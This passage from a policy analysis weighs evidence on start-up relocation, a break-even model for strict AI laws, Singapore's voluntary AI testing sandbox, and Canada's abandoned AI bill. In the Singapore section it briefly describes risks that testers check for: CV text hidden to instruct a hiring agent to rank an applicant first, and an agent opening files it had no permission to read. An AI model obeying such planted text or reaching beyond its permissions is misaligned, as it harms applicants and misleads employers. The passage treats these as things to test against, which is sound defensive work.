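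About 16% expected the Act to help their business, according to the page with the lower figure. If both figures are percentages of the same group of companies, more expected to gain than thought about leaving or giving up. The survey also combines leaving and giving up in one answer, though they affect a country differently. One healthcare start-up told appliedAI that it might stop its high-risk medical work and concentrate on its AI for music. Europe would then lose a medical product but keep the company.

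CCIA's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026) gives the most recent large figure. DutchBasecamp, which supports start-ups, surveyed 155 founders and senior staff between February and June 2026, and 24% had moved their headquarters or were considering it, primarily because of regulation. The published figure doesn't separate those who had moved from those considering it. DutchBasecamp found respondents through its own network, partner organisations and open participation, so founders angry about regulation had more reason to take part. DutchBasecamp doesn't present the result as an estimate for all European start-ups.

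ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports that founders often complained of uncertainty about future AI Act duties before any requirements applied to them. A strict law with settled guidance might have drawn fewer of these complaints.

The figure is even higher in the Netherlands. IO+'s *Ambitious startups consider leaving the Netherlands, says DSA* (2025) describes a survey of 45 Dutch start-ups that had raised venture capital in the previous year. Of these, 37% said they were likely or very likely to move abroad within two years, and 41% said it was unlikely or very unlikely. In interviews, founders blamed a shortage of capital and Europe's small, fragmented markets as well as regulation.

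### How many firms move

*New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that between 3.3% and 4.3% of European start-ups with venture capital relocate, compared with 0.3–0.5% of comparable start-ups without it. The news site Science|Business reports that the study covered almost 17,000 venture-backed start-ups, which implies roughly 560 to 730 moves.

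Weik, Achleitner and Braun (2024), in *Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups*, found a somewhat higher rate of 6%. An earlier version, in Weik (2023), *Essays on Finance and Entrepreneurship in a Global Venture Capital Landscape*, describes the method. Commercial databases overwrite a company's old address when it moves, so the researchers used archived websites, news stories and business registers to trace where 11,074 start-ups had been based. The start-ups came from 17 European countries and raised their first venture capital between 2000 and 2014. By 2021, 647 had moved their headquarters to another country, 558 of them to the United States.

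Other counts are lower. *The new argonauts*, which uses 20 years of records on venture-backed companies around the world, found that 1,078 of them, or 1.4%, had migrated. Eurice's *EIC Impact Report 2026* puts the rate at 1% among companies backed by the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for innovative start-ups, though EU money may give them a reason to stay.

| Source | Companies | Result |
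|---|---|---|
| IO+ | 45 Dutch start-ups with new funding | 37% likely to move within two years |
| CCIA | 155 European founders and senior staff | 24% had moved or were considering it |
| appliedAI | 113 companies developing AI | 16% considering moving or giving up AI |
| Weik | 11,074 European start-ups | 6% moved |
| Domnick and colleagues | Almost 17,000 European start-ups | 3.3–4.3% moved |
| *The new argonauts* | Venture-backed companies worldwide | 1.4% moved |

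Considering a move is easier than making one, so some gap between the surveys and the counts is natural. The Dutch figures allow a rough comparison. In Weik's data, 6.5% of 355 Dutch start-ups moved abroad over periods of up to two decades. The founders in the Dutch survey expected 37% to leave within two years. They may know of something the older data don't reflect, and the two years don't end until late 2027.

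The counts also miss some departures. They exclude a founder from Lisbon who registers a company in the United States from the start, because there was no Portuguese company to move. Weik's method also leaves out start-ups that moved before raising money and never had a European investor. The firms that leave tend to be valuable. In the published study, the 6% that moved accounted for 17% of the value that all the start-ups created.

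### Why they move

The most detailed account of founders' reasons for relocating is the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups*, published in January 2026. The consultancy EY contacted 440 companies, interviewed 91 and used 71 of the interviews after dropping companies that did not fit the study. The United States was the destination for 55 of the 71, Britain for 13, and Dubai, Singapore and New Zealand for one each.

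All 71 companies had moved only in part. Typically, a company set up an American holding company and hired a sales team in the United States but kept its engineers in Europe. In one version of this, which founders call a "flip", a new American company becomes the owner of the European one. In some cases the American company was little more than a shell, which let the business present itself to investors and clients as American.

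The most important immediate trigger was that American investors prefer American companies, ideally ones registered in Delaware, whose company law they know. Eleven companies said an investor had explicitly asked them to move, and many others moved because they expected to be asked. Founders also wanted access to a single large market and to people experienced in selling new technology.

Founders often brought up regulation. They thought the AI Act slowed experiments at a stage when they needed to move quickly, but they also complained about the GDPR, monthly tax filings in Germany, compulsory visits to notaries and laws that make it hard to dismiss staff. Repealing a country's AI rules would leave most of these complaints unresolved.

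The European Investment Bank warns that its sample doesn't represent EU start-ups as a whole. The more serious problem is that EY's list consisted almost entirely of companies that had already left. To learn whether the AI Act drives firms out, one would also have to ask those that stayed. If they complain about it just as much, the complaints can't explain why some firms leave and others stay. Many of the companies had also moved several years earlier, before the AI Act existed, so their founders were partly describing how Europe looked to them after they had left.

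Weik did compare start-ups that left with those that stayed, but he looked at investors, not regulation. European start-ups with an American investor in their first funding round were about 10 percentage points more likely to move their headquarters. The gap was 11 points when he compared them with similar start-ups that had no foreign investor. Moves peaked in the year the foreign money arrived, with no rise beforehand. Start-ups with Californian investors tended to move to California, which suggests that the investors wanted them close by, not just at a convenient legal address. The link between investors and moves was much stronger for start-ups that had no revenue and so needed outside money most.

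Differences in relocation rates between countries fit the size of the home market and the supply of local capital much better than they fit the strictness of digital rules. According to Science|Business, 14.9% of Romania's venture-backed start-ups relocated, 8.8% of Bulgaria's and 7.7% of Lithuania's, compared with 1.9% in Italy and Spain. The GDPR and the AI Act are the same in all five countries, though national tax and employment laws differ. Smaller economies should expect to lose a larger share of their start-ups than large ones do, whatever they decide about AI. Canada lost many of its most promising start-ups even though it had no AI statute.

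The clearest case against strict rules in this material is a single comment in the appliedAI survey. An unnamed investor said that when it made its first significant investment in a high-risk AI start-up from the EU, it moved the company's legal seat to the United States purely because of the risk of such rules. That was in 2022, before the EU passed the law. The comment shows that the risk of strict rules can lead a firm to move its legal seat, but not how often this happens.

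None of these studies tests whether more of the firms covered by a strict law left after it took effect. Such a rise would also be easy to misread, because departures were already increasing before the GDPR applied. In Weik's data, about 4% of start-ups that first raised venture capital in 2000 later moved, compared with more than 8% of those that first raised it in 2013. The AI Act can't be tested this way until its high-risk duties start.

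Counting departures could even make a harmful law look good. Suppose American investors back 100 of a country's start-ups each year, and ten of those move to America as a result. If a strict law leads American investors to make a fifth fewer deals, roughly the drop in American-led deals in Europe after the GDPR, they back 80 start-ups and eight move. Two fewer start-ups leave each year, but only because 20 fewer have American investors.

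### What leaves with a headquarters

Domnick and colleagues found that 97% of the venture-backed start-ups that relocate keep some operations at home, and only about three-quarters of their chief executives move in person. They point out that a "virtual" relocation can help the home country if it brings in foreign capital and the company grows.

But a "partial" move can still put most of a company's staff abroad. Weik found staff figures for 26 relocated start-ups that later sold shares on a stock exchange. On average, 65% of their employees worked outside the country where the company began, compared with under 10% for start-ups that had kept their headquarters at home. These 26 were the most successful movers, so the typical one probably has a smaller share of its staff abroad, but they are also the companies a government would most like to keep.

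A partial move also changes what counts as an export. Suppose a software company in Tallinn sells $10 million a year to customers abroad, then reorganizes under an American parent company. The customers now pay the parent, which pays $6 million for the Estonian engineers' work. Estonia still records that $6 million as exports, but no longer records the other $4 million, which includes the profit and the sales staff's pay.

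### Moves towards stricter rules

Premise 5 also covers firms arriving, and advocates of strict rules need some firms to arrive. None of these studies names an AI company that moved to work under stricter rules, but most looked at companies leaving Europe and so were unlikely to find one. The moves they do describe were made for customers and money. For example, Whelan writes in *How Ireland can retain the tech giants of the future* that Protex AI, an Irish company whose software analyses workplace safety, moved its leadership to Boston to grow faster in the American market. Austria's proposal that the EU host Anthropic was only an invitation.

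Britain is the most useful comparison for a smaller economy. In Weik's data it attracted 18 start-ups from other European countries, more than any of its neighbours, but lost 186. Some founders who had moved there told the European Investment Bank's interviewers that Brexit had made Britain less attractive by adding regulatory complexity. In hindsight, they said, they might have gone straight to the United States. A smaller economy whose AI law differed from a large neighbour's would create the same kind of complexity, even if its law were no stricter.

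### The comparison with pollution rules

Economists have studied for much longer whether strict environmental rules drive factories away, and firms do respond to such rules. The economist Michael Greenstone compared US counties that the Clean Air Act put under strict rules with counties under lighter ones. Between 1972 and 1987, polluting industries in the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to those in the other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to the lighter counties, so the country as a whole lost fewer. Moving production abroad is harder, which may be why environmental rules have had only small effects on trade.

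A company can't escape the EU's AI Act just by moving, because the Act applies to products sold in the EU. If it moves from Berlin to Boston and keeps selling in Germany, it still has to comply. A factory that moves does escape a pollution rule, because the rule applies to the place where the factory stands. This weakens the concern that AI rules might drive away more firms than pollution rules did because software companies are easier to move than steel mills. The Act does have loopholes. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways to avoid the Act, gives the example of putting a human decision-maker between the AI system and its European user.

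A smaller economy has to choose between these two designs, and the one that might help sales abroad also gives exporters a reason to leave. If the law covers only AI that firms sell at home, an exporter has little reason to leave because its foreign sales are exempt, but a foreign hospital learns nothing from the law about the product it is buying. If the law also covers exports, the hospital can rely on it, but a firm with mostly foreign customers can escape nearly all of it by moving abroad and giving up a small home market. A law that covered any system developed in the country would at least still apply to a company that moved only its legal seat.

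### A break-even example

Suppose firms in a smaller economy sell $10 billion of digital services a year abroad, of which $3 billion goes to a market that grants their country recognition. Recognition raises sales in that market by 8%, which is in the upper part of the estimated range for EU adequacy decisions. The cost of the strict law cuts all foreign sales by 2%, an early estimate of the GDPR's effect on exposed companies. The country gains $240 million in sales and loses $200 million, a net gain of $40 million.

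The gain applies to one market and the loss to all of them. The policy therefore pays only if

*s* × *g* > *l* + *e*

where *s* is the recognising market's share of foreign sales, *g* is the percentage gain there, *l* is the percentage loss on all foreign sales and *e* is the percentage of foreign sales that disappears because firms leave. With no exits, *s* has to be more than 2/8, or 25%. A country that sells mostly to its recognising neighbour could pass that test easily, while one that sells mostly to the United States would probably fail it.

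| Assumptions | Gain in recognising market | Loss on all foreign sales | Sales lost to exits | Net result | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8% | 2% | 0% | +$40 million | 25% |
| Smaller gain | 3% | 2% | 0% | −$110 million | 67% |
| Smaller loss | 8% | 0.5% | 0% | +$190 million | 6% |
| Some exits | 8% | 2% | 0.4% | 0 | 30% |
| More exits | 8% | 2% | 1% | −$60 million | 38% |

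In the starting case, the gain disappears if firms with just 0.4% of foreign sales leave. That is about one firm in 700 if those leaving are nearly three times as large as the average firm, as the relocated start-ups were in value. If leaving firms keep 60% of their exports at home, as the company in Tallinn did, firms with 1% of foreign sales could move before the gain disappeared.

The example also leaves out the delay before recognition brings any gain. If the 2% loss is permanent and the gain starts only after five years, the country loses $1 billion before recognition and needs another 25 years to recover it at a net $40 million a year. If the loss lasts only one year, as the fall in profits after the GDPR roughly did, the country loses $200 million and recovers it in the first year of recognition. Whether the cost of a strict law fades therefore affects the result more than any plausible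 change in the 8%.

Firms also keep only part of each extra dollar of sales as profit. If they keep 20 cents, $40 million of additional sales brings in $8 million, and 54 companies paying $150,000 each to comply would use up all of it.

These numbers show which quantities matter, but they can't be used to predict the effect of an AI law. The 8% concerns privacy law and is a gain relative to other trade. If the gain were close to zero, as in the estimates of smaller economies' total digital trade, no share of sales would be large enough. The 2% would also be zero if it were based on the published version of the GDPR research. The two figures come from different laws and different companies, and the 2% may already include some sales lost when firms left, so adding exits could count those sales twice. Nobody has yet estimated how many firms leave a smaller economy because of its AI law.

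## Singapore's voluntary testing as a national selling point

Singapore is the usual example of a country that treats trust as a business strategy. It is awkward for advocates of strict rules because it has no general AI law, and nearly everything it offers AI companies is voluntary.

The government is open about its commercial aims. In May 2026 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, argued that a company choosing where to put an AI research centre should consider whether the surroundings are trusted and well governed. She suggested that such a place could in time draw more companies than one that was "purely fast-moving", as quoted by Md Nur in *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*. The same week, the government updated its AI strategy to position Singapore as a global testing hub for industrial AI and AI agents, according to Galvez (2026) in *Singapore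 refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment*. Teo was predicting what companies will come to value, and she cited no company that had chosen Singapore for this reason.

### From a toolkit to accredited testers

Singapore announced AI Verify in May 2022, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*. The body behind it is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital industry. Bird & Bird's *AI as a digital asset* lists its three parts: a testing framework, a software toolkit and a testing report. A company uses them to check its own system against 11 principles, such as transparency, fairness and human oversight. The software runs technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* explains. It can't measure principles like human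 oversight, so for those a company has to rely on evidence about its procedures.

IMDA also wrote guidance on how companies should manage AI. It published a general framework in 2020, one for generative AI in 2024 and one for AI agents in January 2026. The agent framework advises companies to require human approval before an agent does anything high-stakes or irreversible, and to tell people when they are dealing with an agent. Companies that ignore this advice face no penalty under the framework.

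In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, moved from issuing guidance to arranging outside testing. Their pilot paired 17 companies and public bodies that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They made the scheme permanent in July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

Companies in the sandbox needed to know which testers were competent. On 18 May 2026, Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, and the foundation launched it on 14 October. According to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026), it began with the Singapore business of the accountancy group PwC and four testing specialists, Resaro, Vulcan, AIDX Tech and Knovel Engineering. The foundation examines each firm's technical skill, finances and capacity, and accredits it for particular kinds of test.

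The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* includes a commitment to do business in Singapore among its criteria for accreditation, which is free and lasts 12 months. A foreign testing firm that opens an office there may be doing so to meet this criterion, so the office would not show that Singapore's reputation had attracted the firm.

### One hiring system in the sandbox

The recruitment software company impress.ai put SAVOS, an AI agent that helps employers hire, through the sandbox, with Asenion as the tester. The AI Verify Foundation lists this as one of 13 recent cases in *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026).

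The sandbox accepts systems that are in use or about to be. They must be built on a large language model or something similar, and testing them must add to what IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation already know. An outside firm tests the finished application, not the general-purpose model underneath it. The rules in IMDA and the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) require the outside firm to run the tests, in its own computing environment or the customer's. The work takes up to three months, according to the OECD's entry on the scheme, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

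IMDA's Starter Kit, a guide to testing applications built on language models, sets out four risks to consider. For a hiring agent they might look like this:

| Risk in the Starter Kit | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent invents a qualification that an applicant doesn't have |
| Undesirable content | It sends an applicant an insulting message |
| Data disclosure | It shows one applicant's salary history to another |
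| Adversarial prompts | An applicant hides text in a CV that tells the agent to rank them first |

Participants are also told to consider unfair treatment and whether a person can step in. None of this is compulsory, and a company can skip parts of the Starter Kit, though IMDA asks it to explain why. In October 2026, too late for SAVOS, IMDA published a second kit, for testing agents. Testers using it are meant to examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final answer, since an agent could produce a sensible shortlist after opening files it had no permission to read.

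Suppose a German employer wants to know whether SAVOS ranks women below equally qualified men. The sandbox requires participants to publish limited details, including the risks they considered, the tests they ran and the difficulties they met, but not the results, which stay with the company and its tester. The employer can therefore learn whether and how anyone checked for sex discrimination, but has to ask impress.ai for the results.

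An employer who reads the public case study knows that impress.ai has test results. If the company refused to share them, even under a confidentiality agreement, the employer would have reason to suspect they were bad. This makes confidentiality less of a problem, but only for buyers who know to ask, and small foreign customers probably don't.

The foundation also warns that even an accredited firm's assessment doesn't cover changes made afterwards. The strict law was most useful to the hospital buying a scan reader when an update caused a fault that the supplier might prefer to hide. In that case, Singapore's sandbox gives a buyer no protection beyond the contract.

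Testing also doesn't give impress.ai legal access to Europe. Neither IMDA nor the foundation issues a certificate. If SAVOS ranks applicants, it will be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and impress.ai will need a conformity assessment and a European representative, just as the Wellington company would. The test records could supply some of the technical documents.

Accreditation might give a foreign buyer more confidence in the tester, but SAVOS can't benefit from it yet. Asenion expressed interest in the programme in May but was not in the first group in October. It may not have applied in time.

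### Mapping to American and international standards

IMDA has tried to make this work reusable abroad. IMDA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish "crosswalks", documents that match each part of AI Verify to the corresponding part of NIST's guidance on AI risk. The first came out in 2023, and a 2025 version covers generative AI. AI Verify also maps to ISO/IEC 42001 and to the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, according to Andrews's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*.

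Suppose gathering evidence for each of two frameworks costs a company $50,000, and 70% of the evidence for the first also fits the second. A company that gathers all the evidence separately spends $100,000, while one that uses a crosswalk to reuse the shared evidence spends $65,000.

Large companies seem to value Singapore's use of NIST and ISO standards. Derek Ho, a privacy executive at Mastercard, told Andrews that it lets the company apply the same controls in several countries. Mastercard's experience came from a 2023 Singapore sandbox for privacy technology, so his comment is about the general approach, not the AI tests. He also describes lower costs for a multinational, not higher sales for a Singaporean exporter.

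The crosswalk to NIST's framework can save a company time when American customers ask for that framework in a contract, but the framework is voluntary, so matching it satisfies no American law on its own. Mapping to ISO/IEC 42001 likewise doesn't produce an ISO certificate. A company has to hire a certifier for that. Singapore has accredited certifiers for the standard since February 2025, under a separate programme described in the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025).

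Foreign competitors can use the crosswalks as well. IMDA's Project Moonshot, a tool for testing language models, is free to download, so a developer in Kuala Lumpur can run the same tests and fill in the same tables as one in Singapore. This is good for AI safety in the region but gives Singapore's developers little that their rivals can't copy. Any lasting advantage is more likely to go to firms that sell testing, or to come from Singapore's reputation.

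### What 30 tests show

By May 2026, the scheme had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 "geographies". According to Md Nur, that count starts in February 2025, so it includes the pilot. The pilot had 17 deployers and the latest group has 13, or 30 in total. If each deployer tested one application, the permanent sandbox tested fewer applications in its first ten months than the pilot did in about three.

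The slower pace doesn't prove that demand fell, because the sandbox turns away applications that would teach its organisers nothing new. It might have refused a company with an ordinary customer service chatbot, for example. The 14 sectors also partly reflect the organisers' choices. IMDA was planning to pay part of the testers' fees, and some testers had worked for free, so even a large number of applications would be weak evidence of companies' willingness to pay full price.

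Many of the 13 latest applications were never likely to be exported. They include a chatbot that helps junior doctors at Changi General Hospital look up guidelines, a legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law, and a chatbot that answers managers' questions at the property company City Developments. Testing may have made these systems safer or encouraged staff to use them. When IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, launched the accreditation programme, he said the objective was to help organisations adopt AI with more confidence.

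One case comes closer to an export. Vulcan tested an internal chatbot that works in Thai and English for Kasikorn Business Technology Group, part of a Thai banking group. If a Thai company pays a tester in Singapore, Singapore has exported a testing service. Britain is also trying to build a testing industry. In its account, the foundation doesn't say what the Thai company paid, if anything, or where Vulcan did the work.

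There appear to be no public figures on the exports or contracts that resulted from testing, or on foreign testers that opened offices because of the programme. The closest examples are weak. Resaro has joint headquarters in Singapore and Europe, according to IMDA, but that doesn't explain why it chose Singapore. Resaro also has a partnership with Temus, a company owned by the state investor Temasek, but TechNode Global describes it as serving public and private clients in Singapore, which is domestic business.

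Standard Chartered, a British bank that took part in the pilot, told Andrews that the test let it compare its methods with those of outside specialists. The application it tested was still at the trial stage in autumn 2025. The comparison benefited the bank, but improving internal software doesn't necessarily lead to sales.

### Tax, talent and location

Singapore would attract technology companies even without AI Verify. It has low corporate taxes, a large financial centre, an English-speaking workforce and a location between China, India and the rest of South-East Asia. It had all of these long before AI Verify launched in 2022, so a company that opens an AI lab there today may be responding to any of them.

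The government was also funding AI adoption while it built the testing schemes. Among Singapore's larger firms, the share using AI rose from 44% to 62.5% in 2024, according to a government release carried in AAP's *Building AI-Ready Enterprises* (2026). The pilot can't have caused that rise, because it began in 2025. AI Verify was already available in 2024, but so was ChatGPT, which could also explain the rise.

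Despite these advantages, Singapore is not unusually successful at attracting AI money. Andrews reports that its private AI investment and number of AI companies were near the middle of the countries in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. It ranked 11th on a separate index of responsible AI governance. It isn't clear from these rankings whether investment would be lower without the governance.

Companies that went through the sandbox could be compared with similar companies that applied and didn't get in, but 30 cases are too few for this to work well. If 30% of untested companies win a new foreign customer in a year and testing raises that to 40%, then 12 of 30 tested companies would win one instead of nine. But even if testing had no effect, the number of companies winning a customer would differ by at least three between two groups of 30 about half the time. IMDA would need hundreds of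 cases, and would have to ask companies about their foreign sales.

Some of the most important factors, such as access to advanced chips, are outside IMDA's control. CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the United States introduced new restrictions and licensing requirements on sales of these chips to Singapore in November 2026. A reputation for testing chatbots does little to protect a country from such controls.

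### Why there is no general law

Singapore has binding rules that affect AI. An employer that uses a biased hiring tool will be liable under the Workplace Fairness Act once it takes effect. Data protection law covers personal data that a chatbot leaks, and a separate law restricts deepfakes of election candidates. Lim, in *Assurance as Infrastructure*, calls this a dense base of existing law and notes that Parliament can pass a narrow statute within weeks when a gap becomes urgent.

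In finance and health, Singapore's AI-specific rules are less binding than they may appear from abroad. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk, and the health ministry has updated its own. In a written reply to Parliament in July, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) acknowledged that such guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset". Banks must still follow general financial regulation, whether or not they use AI.

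MDDI's main reason for not passing a general AI law is that existing statutes already deal with many of the risks and it can add specific rules where they fall short. In an earlier answer about content filters and watermarks, MDDI (2026) gave the additional reason that testing standards are still developing. If a law required tests that nobody yet knew how to do well, companies might spend heavily on paperwork of little use. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because standards were late.

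Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Andrews that Singapore is small and closely connected to other countries, so if it regulated too quickly, companies could take advantage of different rules elsewhere and Singapore might lose growth. The evidence on relocation suggests that few companies move because of regulation alone, but a foreign company can choose not to launch a product in a market of six million people.

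The case against relying on voluntary tests is that careless companies don't volunteer. Companies that do volunteer can help choose what to test, withhold poor results and still publish a case study. Taking part in the sandbox is cheap and no one fails in public, so unsafe suppliers can join too, and a foreign buyer learns very little from participation alone. A buyer who sees the full results learns much more, but could learn as much from a private test in a country with no government scheme.

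In May, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the voluntary framework for AI agents into enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) promised monitoring, consultation and adjustments, but did not say what would trigger the change. Another MP, Cai Yinzhou, had asked how the ministry would audit models for compliance with its framework. The ministry cited guidelines and testing tools but described no audit.

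The government's position has shifted since then. In September, Teo compared AI with civil aviation, which passengers trust because of thousands of standards and regulations, and wrote that AI would need "similar set-ups" in time (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). By October, the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to the headline of CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The same month, Parliament passed a bill that replaces voluntary standards for major data centres and cloud providers with mandatory ones. The bill aims to prevent a repeat of a 2023 outage that disrupted banking and payments (Zaidi, 2026, *Singapore passes Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres*).

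### Strictness, clarity or state-backed testing

Singapore's experience shows, at most, that a smaller economy can become known for trustworthy AI without threatening developers with fines. Because Singapore built its reputation without strict rules, its experience doesn't support the claim that such rules bring an export advantage, or show that they would have failed.

According to Md Nur, Singapore presents itself as a place where rules, testing methods and institutions are clearer than elsewhere. The testing methods probably are clearer, since a company can download a guide that names the risks and suggests tests. The law is less clear. IMDA and the foundation warn participants not to expect regulatory certainty from the sandbox, even if a regulator takes part. In May 2026, a legal working group was still raising questions about who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. Companies also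 don't know when a voluntary framework might become compulsory.

State-backed testing has the best support of the three. Many companies can use guides, free software, crosswalks and a list of vetted testers, but few would pay to create them alone. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects no benefit can ignore the scheme, and small developers avoid the fixed costs that a strict law would put on all of them. In the break-even formula for strict rules, the losses on foreign sales and from departing firms would both be close to zero, so even a small gain in exports could justify the scheme if it is cheap to run. But the gain could be zero, because no foreign government accepts these tests in place of its own requirements, and Singapore has published no evidence that foreign buyers pay more for a tested product.

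If Singapore makes some of its safeguards binding for high-risk uses, it could offer a better test of whether strict rules help exports than it has so far, because the same companies would be selling from the same place, under the same taxes, before and after the change. To learn much from the change, the government would have to start recording now what tested and untested companies sell abroad.

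## Canada's abandoned AI bill and South Korea's binding law

Unlike Singapore, Canada and South Korea both set out to write a general AI law. Canada's bill died in January 2025 and the government chose not to revive it, while South Korea's law took effect a year later. Both are smaller economies with strong AI industries, but comparing them shows little so far about the effects of strict rules, because Canada never applied its rules to any company and South Korea has said it won't impose fines until at least January 2027.

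### What Canada's bill would have required

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA would have placed duties on anyone who designed, supplied or managed the operation of "high-impact" AI systems. According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), they would have had to identify and reduce the risk of harm or biased output, and monitor whether their measures worked. They would also have had to keep records, publish a description of the system and notify the government of material harm.

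Most breaches of Canada's bill would have carried a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater. The worst offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5%, and individuals could have gone to prison.

The bill did not define "high-impact" because the government planned to do that later through regulations. If the Wellington company that makes software for ranking job applicants had been in Toronto, it couldn't have known for the bill's first 17 months whether AIDA would cover it. In November 2023 the minister proposed seven high-impact areas, including employment, health care and the moderation of online content, along with new duties for general-purpose AI. Investors could see the size of the fines from the start, but foreign buyers couldn't tell what the law would guarantee.

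### Opposition from both sides

Industry's main complaint was that AIDA might be stricter than the EU's AI Act. Ariel Laver, a technology lawyer at Fasken, thought a "middle power" with the most restrictive law would struggle to keep AI developers (quoted in Mach, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*).

*Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* had earlier described the same bill as milder than the EU's law. Both readings are defensible. The paper appeared in March 2023, before the minister proposed the longer list of duties, and the bill left so much to future regulations that each side could assume the rules it expected.

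Some opponents thought AIDA was too weak. John Lawford of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, told the House of Commons industry committee that C-27 should be "wholly rejected" as an attempt to "grease the rails for business and for AI" (transcript on openparliament.ca). Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) object in *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* that the government tied much of the bill to economic development. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* criticises the act for not covering government, which uses AI in policing and other settings where mistakes can kill, and warns that parts of it might have been unconstitutional.

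In April 2023, about 75 researchers and executives, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, urged Parliament to pass AIDA. But some business leaders disliked even voluntary rules. When the government published a voluntary code for generative AI that September, Tobi Lütke, the head of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, refused to back it and said the country needed builders rather than referees.

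According to Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36 timeline of developments* (2026), AIDA died with Bill C-27 on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was resigning, prorogued Parliament. Prorogation ends the session and kills every unfinished government bill, so AIDA was never voted down. C-27 had been before Parliament for more than 30 months, and Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) notes that tying AIDA to privacy reform had slowed both.

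A political crisis ended AIDA, so the bill's failure is weak evidence that Canadians had weighed strict rules and rejected them. The decision not to reintroduce it is better evidence. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes that decision as a deliberate shift that reflects the industry's criticism.

AIDA's history also makes the figures on start-ups leaving Canada harder to interpret. Canada had no AI law in 2024, but it did have a pending bill with large fines, and the risk of strict rules alone had been enough to sway one investor in the appliedAI survey. If AIDA drove founders away, departures should have eased after the bill died in January 2025, especially among firms building high-impact systems. Until someone checks this, the Canadian figures can't show whether strict rules drive start-ups away.

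### Trust without an AI law

The Canadian government published "AI for All" in June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) calls trust its "north star" and argues that people will use AI only if they trust it, and that the country will benefit only if they use it. It cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems and 44th for AI training and literacy.

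The strategy aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, which would require an increase of about six percentage points a year. Businesses' plans implied a rise of 2.5 points, to 14.5%, by mid-2026. About 8% of small and medium-sized Canadian firms use AI, compared with 18% in France, 26% in Germany and 29–42% in the leading Nordic countries.

All of those European countries follow the GDPR, so strict digital rules don't prevent firms from adopting AI. But the comparison can't show that the rules helped, because the EU's duties for high-risk AI haven't taken effect and the countries also differ in industry, skills and firm size.

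Canada's AI strategy doesn't include a general AI law. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reports in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that Evan Solomon, the AI minister, had said the previous government "over-indexed" on regulation. Geist thinks dropping an EU-style act was justifiable but finds the lack of transparency duties harder to understand. In place of a law, the government offers a voluntary Canada Trusted AI Certification. Its value as an export signal will depend on how demanding the tests are and who checks them.

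The strategy relies on other tools to promote exports. The government wants to buy from Canadian AI companies, help them raise growth capital and align technical standards with partner countries. It says that in the past year Canada signed 20 economic and defence partnerships, 11 of which cover AI, and secured nearly C$100 billion in foreign investment commitments. Much of that money is unrelated to AI, but Canada attracted all of it without an AI statute. Any partners drawn by trust in Canada must have trusted its courts, institutions or politics.

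### The privacy bill and Canada's standing in Europe

Canada has dropped its plans for an AI law but tightened its plans for privacy law. Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace PIPEDA, a private-sector privacy act from 2000. According to the Government of Canada (2026), the bill would create a right to have personal data deleted in some circumstances, require more transparency about automated decisions, and require privacy risk assessments before data is sent abroad. Its maximum penalties match AIDA's.

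C-36 would require the Toronto company to explain how its software uses applicants' data. Unlike AIDA, it would not create a general duty to test for bias.

The bill matters for exports because it would replace the law on which Canada's EU adequacy decision depends. That decision, which the European Commission adopted in December 2001, covers data sent to organisations that are "subject to" PIPEDA, so the Commission will probably have to amend or replace it once Parliament repeals the relevant part of PIPEDA. When the Commission confirmed Canada's status in January 2024, it recommended writing into statute some protections that then existed only in guidance and case law. C-36 could do this.

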